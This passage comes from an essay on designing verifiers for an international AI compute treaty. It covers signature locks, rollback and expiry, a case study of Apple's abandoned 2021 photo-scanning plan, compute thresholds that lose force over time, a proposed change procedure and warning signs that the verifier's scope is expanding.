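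The signature lock is most developed in proposals for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor to each AI chip. The second processor could enforce rules, and the power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that the chips accept an update only if all the parties, or a large fraction of them, have signed it.

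With two states, either can refuse a change. In a larger treaty, the difference between "all" and "a large fraction" matters because a majority could widen the rules for everyone else, as the OPCW's members did in 2018.

No state could suddenly rewrite the rules under such a scheme, but a state that makes its own AI chips could gradually leave it by producing chips without the extra processor. According to the paper, this would take time and let others react. A state that imports all its chips doesn't have that option, so the lock constrains it more. A stronger state can also obtain another state's signature by threatening to cut off trade, and that signature would look the same as a voluntary one.

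A signature lock also makes expansions hard to reverse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests combining firmware restrictions with rollback protection, which sensibly prevents anyone from reinstalling an older version that may contain a known flaw. But once both states have signed a broader question, rollback protection also blocks a return to the narrower one, and the state that prefers the broader question can refuse to sign any replacement.

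An expiry date avoids this if the states sign the expansion and the return to the narrower question together. The verifier doesn't need a clock, because a host can stop supplying logs for a question that has expired. If the whole agreement expires, however, a state planning a forbidden run can wait for it to lapse, and each renewal is a chance to demand more.

Hardware that reacts to tampering can make a lock harder to break. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an enclosure that can permanently disable a chip before an attacker can get around the rules. But a host that wanted a few weeks without checks might trigger this on purpose, so the states would need a spare verifier that both had already inspected.

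Using separate devices would do little to restrict a language model unless each device stored its model and prompt in memory that nobody can rewrite. A limit on output bits would not prevent someone from asking the model a new question with the same three possible answers.

Host custody restrains the inspecting party, but the host can still hand over the data under pressure. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* describes a Sandia prototype that records encrypted measurements and lets inspectors evaluate them later, wherever they like. This is more convenient for inspectors, but the host can no longer refuse a particular evaluation, so the encryption alone has to restrict what inspectors can calculate.

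Two governments that both want a broader verifier can remove any of these locks. The companies that own the data centres and the people who use their models might object, but they haven't signed the agreement and have no veto. Public records and locks that are slow to remove help them most, by giving them time to protest or go to court.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

Apple's 2021 plan to look for images of child sexual abuse is a good test of whether technical limits persuade people. iPhones would have compared photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, with a list of known abuse images. In Apple's (2021) design, the phone calculated a fingerprint of each photo that stayed the same if someone resized or cropped it. The phone couldn't determine whether a photo matched. Apple's servers could decrypt small copies of the matching photos only after an account exceeded a threshold,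 initially about 30 matches. An employee would then look at them before reporting anyone.

Apple's design included several of the locks in the table:

- The list could contain only images that child safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions had supplied.
- The list and the matching software were part of the phone's operating system, which was the same worldwide, and Apple could not update them separately.
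- Apple would publish a fingerprint of the whole list, which users could compare with the one on their phones.
- Outside auditors could confirm that every entry came from the participating organisations.

Apple also promised to refuse requests to add other kinds of images. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that the multiple-country rule and the public threshold came after the first round of criticism.

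The protection against false alarms was strong. In a test on 100 million innocent photographs, Apple found three false matches. To set the threshold, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and aimed for less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging an account. If the errors were independent, a threshold of 30 matches would achieve this even for an account with five million photos.

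*Analyzing Cryptography in Context* (Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, 2026) says that hardly anyone questioned the soundness of Apple's security proofs. Critics objected that the system put too much trust in Apple's operators and gave users no way to detect abuse. *Bugs in our Pockets* argues that a government could use the system to identify dissidents by having pictures of protest leaders added to the list. The two-jurisdiction requirement would not necessarily prevent this, because governments such as Russia and Belarus could cooperate. Apple could also drop the requirement or lower the threshold under pressure. It had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

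Apple said its employees would stop this kind of attack because they would see that the pictures showed no abuse and would not report the account. A government would therefore have to coerce the employees as well as corrupt the list. That is a real obstacle, but it depends on the company, not the cryptography. Users couldn't check the list themselves because the images on it are illegal to possess. They could tell from the published fingerprint that the list had changed, but not what the new entries depicted.

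Engadget's *Researchers say they built a CSAM detection system like Apple's* reports a similar warning from Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, two Princeton researchers who had built such a system. They said their system "could be easily repurposed for surveillance and censorship."

Apple's system had a second matching test, which ran on its servers. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, notes that Apple could change this test without changing anyone's phone software. This would help Apple fix a compromised test, but inspecting the phone would not reveal the change. Canetti and colleagues found another gap, which they believe nobody had publicly discussed. If Apple stored the photos using convergent encryption, in which identical files produce identical encrypted copies, it could identify users with fewer matches than the threshold.

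Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to an email from Sarah Gardner, who heads the child safety campaign Heat Initiative. In its reply, Apple (2023) asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to search for political activity or religious persecution. Apple's 2021 document had offered technical answers to nearly the same question.

Apple gave other reasons for withdrawing, including that scanning would create new openings for data thieves, so the critics' argument about the list may not have been decisive. But the case suggests that strong limits on a system's output won't reassure people who think someone else controls what it looks for. The two states would be in a better position than Apple's users, since each could read the question and refuse to sign a new one, but the data centres' customers would be in much the same position as those users.

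Apple still faced pressure to scan after it dropped the plan. In July 2026 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit over its failure to stop abuse images on iCloud, finding that no existing law required companies to look for them and that lawmakers should fix the problem (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026). *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026) reports that a related case from West Virginia will continue in state court. A legislature can override a company's decision not to build a scanning tool by requiring one.

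### Errors and outdated questions

A lock that prevents people from adding new questions to the verifier can also prevent them from fixing its errors. For example, if the verifier's program undercounts one common type of arithmetic by half, a state exploiting the error has a strong incentive not to sign the correction.

Making repairs easy is dangerous too. *Bugs in our Pockets* describes how French and Dutch police compromised the update server of Encrochat, a messaging app used by drug dealers, and sent out a doctored version that made messages easy to intercept. Anyone who can repair the verifier without the other side's approval could do something similar.

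The question itself may also become outdated. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons haven't fundamentally changed. They expect inspection rules for AI to need continuous revision because AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months. Even the chemical rules did not cover Novichok agents until 27 months after the Salisbury attack, longer than the slowest of those AI cycles.

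Training compute is likely to become a less useful measure over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the amount needed halved every year, then five years after a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP was set, a state could stay just under it and secretly train a model that would have needed about $3.2\times10^{26}$ FLOP at the start.

The states could write an annual halving of the limit into the specification from the beginning, so that it fell without a new negotiation. The check would then become more intrusive every year, even though the wording of the question stayed the same. After five years the limit would be about $3.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP, which the site in the earlier example could reach in about 11 hours. If the lower threshold for each weekly check fell at the same rate, it would drop from $5\times10^{22}$ to about $1.6\times10^{21}$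 FLOP. A gap of 78 seconds in the whole site's records would then produce "cannot tell", where the original threshold allowed nearly 42 minutes.

A schedule also wouldn't help if laboratories improved their systems mainly by letting finished models work for longer, because a limit on training would miss this however low it was. Cankaya already considers total training compute too coarse to expose covert AI development. The two states would probably have to change the question eventually, and it would be better to agree in advance on how to do so.

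### A change procedure for the 20 data centres

The procedure should make repairs quick and expansions slow. It could work as follows:

1. Either state may propose a change. The proposal must state whether it affects the question, the records the verifier reads, the permitted answers, who receives the verdicts or what happens after a "yes".
2. Both states publish the current and proposed wording. If the inspecting party has hidden some of its selection rules, it publishes only a fingerprint of those.
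3. Engineers from both sides run the old and new versions on the invented logs whose correct answers the states have already agreed. The change counts as a repair only if it has none of the effects listed in the first step and the answers differ only on logs that both states accept as examples of the fault.
4. A repair takes effect as soon as both states have signed it. Any other change also needs both signatures and must wait 26 weeks after publication.
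5. An expansion lasts for 52 weeks. When the states sign it, they also sign a copy of the old question with a higher version number, so that rollback protection doesn't prevent its return.
6. Neither state may suspend the existing check because the other has refused a change.
7. A state that suspects a serious fault may pause the verdicts for up to two weeks, once every six months. The equipment keeps fingerprinting the records during the pause, and the verifier runs the missed checks afterwards.

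The 26-week wait matches how long hosts keep their logs. By the time a new question took effect, the host would have deleted all logs from before the proposal became public, except records involved in a dispute, which remain subject to the original question. So nobody could use the new question to search a state's past. The drawback is that a necessary expansion would take as long as the shortest AI cycle in the Uppsala estimate.

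The test on invented logs could miss changes that appear only on real ones. The pause could also be abused to delay the discovery of a forbidden run until the run had nearly finished. No machine can enforce the sixth rule. A state could still threaten to leave the agreement, but the rule would at least make clear that refusing an expansion is not a violation.

### Signs that the scope is expanding

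Officials on both sides could watch for these signs:

- The fingerprint in the weekly attestation changes without a matching entry in the public record.
- Engineers describe a change as a repair, but it alters answers that nobody had disputed.
- The host has to supply more types of records than the specification lists.
- The number of second checks rises although the number of "yes" answers does not.
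- A new cable, disk or computer appears in the verifier's room.
- The states renew a temporary question for a second time.
- An agency that the agreement doesn't name cites a verdict, for example when it refuses an export licence.
- The share of "cannot tell" answers rises for several months, and politicians begin to cite it as a reason for more access.

A government can easily hide its use of old verdicts, because it doesn't have to say why it refused a licence or imposed a sanction. The other state could compare the dates of such decisions with those of "yes" answers, but with only a few "yes" answers a year, a match would prove very little.
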